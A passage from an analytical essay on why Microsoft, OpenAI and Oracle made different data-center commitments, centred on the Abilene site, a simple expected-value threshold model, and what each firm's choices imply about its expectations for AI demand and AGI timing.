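In March 2026 the companies briefly switched roles. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene after prolonged talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta considered leasing the site, but Microsoft took it. On March 27 Crusoe announced that it would build two buildings and a 900 MW power plant there for Microsoft, next to the eight buildings of the OpenAI campus. O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026) reports that the whole complex is planned to reach 2.1 GW. The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* puts Microsoft's share at roughly 700 MW, about a fifth of the capacity SemiAnalysis says Microsoft had paused.

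OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had considered expanding at Abilene but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. He said it had more than half a dozen other US sites under development. Nadella gave a similar explanation for Microsoft's pause, saying the company wanted to build the same things somewhere else.

In OpenAI's case, later events support the explanation. Four months after giving up the Abilene site, OpenAI raised its spending forecast by at least a quarter, so the decision did not reflect a loss of faith in AI. Microsoft's decision to drop sites in 2024 does not by itself show a loss of faith either.

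The deal also weakens one of Nadella's explanations. In November 2025 he used Texas as his example of a place that could not serve European customers, but four months later Microsoft was willing to take 700 MW in a remote part of the state. Location can't have been decisive, at least once Microsoft was short of capacity.

### How the same belief can lead to different decisions

A simple model shows why two companies with identical expectations might build very different amounts. Suppose each must decide now whether to pay for a block of data centers. Let p be the chance that demand turns out high. If it does, the company gains G compared with not building, and if it does not, the company loses L. Building is worthwhile on average when p × G is larger than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as:

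p > L / (G + L)

A company with G = 10 and L = 2 should build if it thinks the chance of high demand is above 17%. For a second company with G = 3 and L = 2, the threshold is 40%. If both believe the chance is 30%, building is worth +1.6 on average to the first and −0.5 to the second, so only the first builds.

The numbers are illustrative, but their 3-to-2 ratio matches the earlier rough estimate of a $150 billion gain against a loss of about $100 billion for hosting OpenAI on Oracle's terms.

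An outsider can infer little about p from the decisions alone. The company that builds must put the chance above 17%, and the one that holds back must put it below 40%. The company that holds back could even be the more optimistic of the two, since a company that put the chance at 35% would hold back while one that put it at 20% would build.

OpenAI resembles the company with more to gain. It sells little besides AI, and in January 2025 The Information reported that Altman was not getting enough servers from Microsoft to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI could lose its whole business if it fell behind, so it has a lot to gain from building even without AGI. Its potential losses are limited because suppliers cannot collect more money than OpenAI has.

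How much OpenAI could lose depends on contract terms that outsiders have not seen. AIStockWire found no public information on whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its $730 billion in contracts. By contrast, Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing mark $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments for computing it might never use.

Microsoft stood to gain less from each extra data center because it already had a large stake in OpenAI, a license to its models and a share of its revenue. If OpenAI's success were worth 10 units to Microsoft, and 7 of those came from these three sources regardless of who hosted OpenAI, building the data centers would add only 3.

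Microsoft also risked losing more than the cost of idle buildings. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft's stake in it would fall in value just as the data centers built for it lost their tenant. Those data centers would take money, power and chips from older customers, who also pay for databases and storage. Nadella told Patel that much of Azure's profit would come from those services. He worried that a single breakthrough in model design could make a network built for one kind of model obsolete.

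The argument from Microsoft's stake is weaker for 2024, because under the contract at that time, a declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's access to new models. An executive who expected AGI soon could not have counted on the full 7, and would have had more reason to make money by renting computing capacity to OpenAI. Microsoft held back anyway, which is slight evidence that its executives did not expect AGI soon or trusted the contract's profit test to delay any declaration.

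Oracle is a better comparison than OpenAI, because Oracle and Microsoft were considering the same job. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say the big cloud companies could easily have matched Oracle's prices but generally wanted higher returns, and that Oracle's willingness to borrow made its capital cheaper. Oracle also had a much smaller cloud business to protect and no stake in OpenAI. Even so, Oracle risked far more relative to its size, so its chairman, Larry Ellison, was probably more confident than Nadella that somebody would pay for the capacity, which is a belief about customers rather than about when AGI will arrive.

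### The case that Microsoft believed less

Dylan Patel raised the strongest objection to Nadella's account in the November 2025 interview. He agreed that Microsoft could have given the missing 3.5 GW to OpenAI, but said it could equally have used the capacity for Azure, Office or GitHub Copilot, so Microsoft could have built it without trusting OpenAI.

In the model, a second use for the data centers reduces L. If Microsoft could recover half of its loss by using the capacity itself, L would fall from 2 to 1 and the threshold would fall from 40% to 25%. A company that put the probability at 30% would then build.

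Later events support Patel's view. According to Techzine, by June 2026 Microsoft was sending some of GitHub's work to Amazon's cloud, after a surge in AI-written software contributed to outages. Microsoft also held talks about renting capacity from Oracle. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s talks to lease Oracle cloud capacity have collapsed, report says* relays a report that the talks failed because Oracle's public cloud lacked a certification for handling US government data, though Oracle denied the report.

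But a second use protects Microsoft only against OpenAI's failure. If overall demand for AI had disappointed, Copilot and GitHub would have had spare capacity too, and L would have been almost as large as before. Patel's objection is therefore good evidence that Microsoft expected less demand than it got, but it doesn't show what Microsoft thought about AGI.

Nadella replied that Microsoft might want to build the capacity in other countries and over more years. Earlier in the interview, he had said that what mattered was the next 50 years rather than the next five, and that Microsoft did not have to match every gigawatt its rivals built.

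A 50-year horizon is a reasonable argument for favoring customers who may stay for decades over a laboratory that will probably build its own data centers. But because land and power are the longest-lasting parts of a data center, the same horizon is a poor reason to leave them to competitors.

The remark may reveal more about Nadella's expectations than anything else he said about the pause. Someone who expected machines to do most cognitive work within three years would have little idea which companies would still be buying databases in 2075. Nadella spoke as though business customers would need more of what they already use. This fits his view that AI will take 20 years or more to change the economy.

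The other serious objection is that Nadella did not want to be stuck with one generation of chips for four or five years. But a company that expected transformative AI within that time would hardly have cared. At Epoch AI's prices, the chips and other hardware for 3.5 GW of capacity lose about $17.5 billion in value a year. If AI running on them could do one thousandth of the world's paid work, that work would be worth about $60 billion a year at today's wages.

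In the model, a payoff of that kind makes G very large. With G = 50 and L = 2, the threshold falls below 4%. Microsoft's caution might then mean its executives thought transformative AI within five years was extremely unlikely.

They could also have thought it fairly likely but doubted that Microsoft would keep the gains. Competition could push the price of AI's work far below the wages it replaced. If Nadella is right that most of the benefit will go to companies that use AI, G stays modest for a company that hosts AI even when it is huge for the world.

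The objection about chips is still the best evidence that Nadella and Altman really disagreed about AGI. Nadella may well have thought transformative AI within five years was less likely than Altman did, but their estimates could have differed much less than the deals they signed.

### Observations that would separate the beliefs

Any one of four beliefs could have made Microsoft cautious. A person can hold one without the others, and each would lead a company to behave in a different way.

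| Belief | What a company that held it would do | What Microsoft has done |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | Keep its own research computing small and pay little for rights to later models | Trained its own text model in 2025 on few chips, but bargained for models built after AGI |
| Demand for AI will be weak | Cut back for every customer and avoid renting extra capacity | Froze its own sites in late 2024, then rented from neoclouds from September 2025 |
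| The companies that host AI will keep little of the profit | Refuse to rent bare chips to laboratories, even reliable ones | Turned away newer laboratories in June 2026 |
| OpenAI may be unable to pay | Do the same work for richer customers, or for OpenAI with money up front | Accepted $250 billion more of OpenAI's business in October 2025, on terms not made public |

An expectation of weak demand fits Microsoft's behavior in late 2024 better than its behavior since. Doubt about profits fits the later period, when Microsoft was short of capacity but still turned AI labs away. Its conduct in these periods is not clear evidence either way about AGI.

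Prepayment would be a good test of the worry about OpenAI's credit. 鲍 and 张 report that $75 billion of Oracle's $638 billion backlog involves customers who pay in advance or supply their own chips, which removes much of the risk. If OpenAI had offered Microsoft similar terms and Microsoft had refused, credit risk could not have been the main reason, but nobody has reported such an offer.

The most useful figure for judging Microsoft's expectations about AGI would be the computing power it gives its own researchers, because Nadella says this should grow on a schedule rather than in response to customer demand. At his suggested rate of ten times every two years, a team that used 15,000 H100 chips in 2025 would have the equivalent of 150,000 in 2027, which is less than one Fairwater building provides. If Microsoft gave its researchers several such buildings while Azure's customers were still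 waiting for capacity, that would suggest it expected AGI soon.

OpenAI's beliefs would be easier to judge if it published its contracts. It will probably have to disclose the main terms if it goes public, as Anthropic has done. If OpenAI can cancel most of the $688 billion cheaply, signing the contracts required little confidence in AI. If it owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, its leaders have risked the company on demand that does not yet exist.
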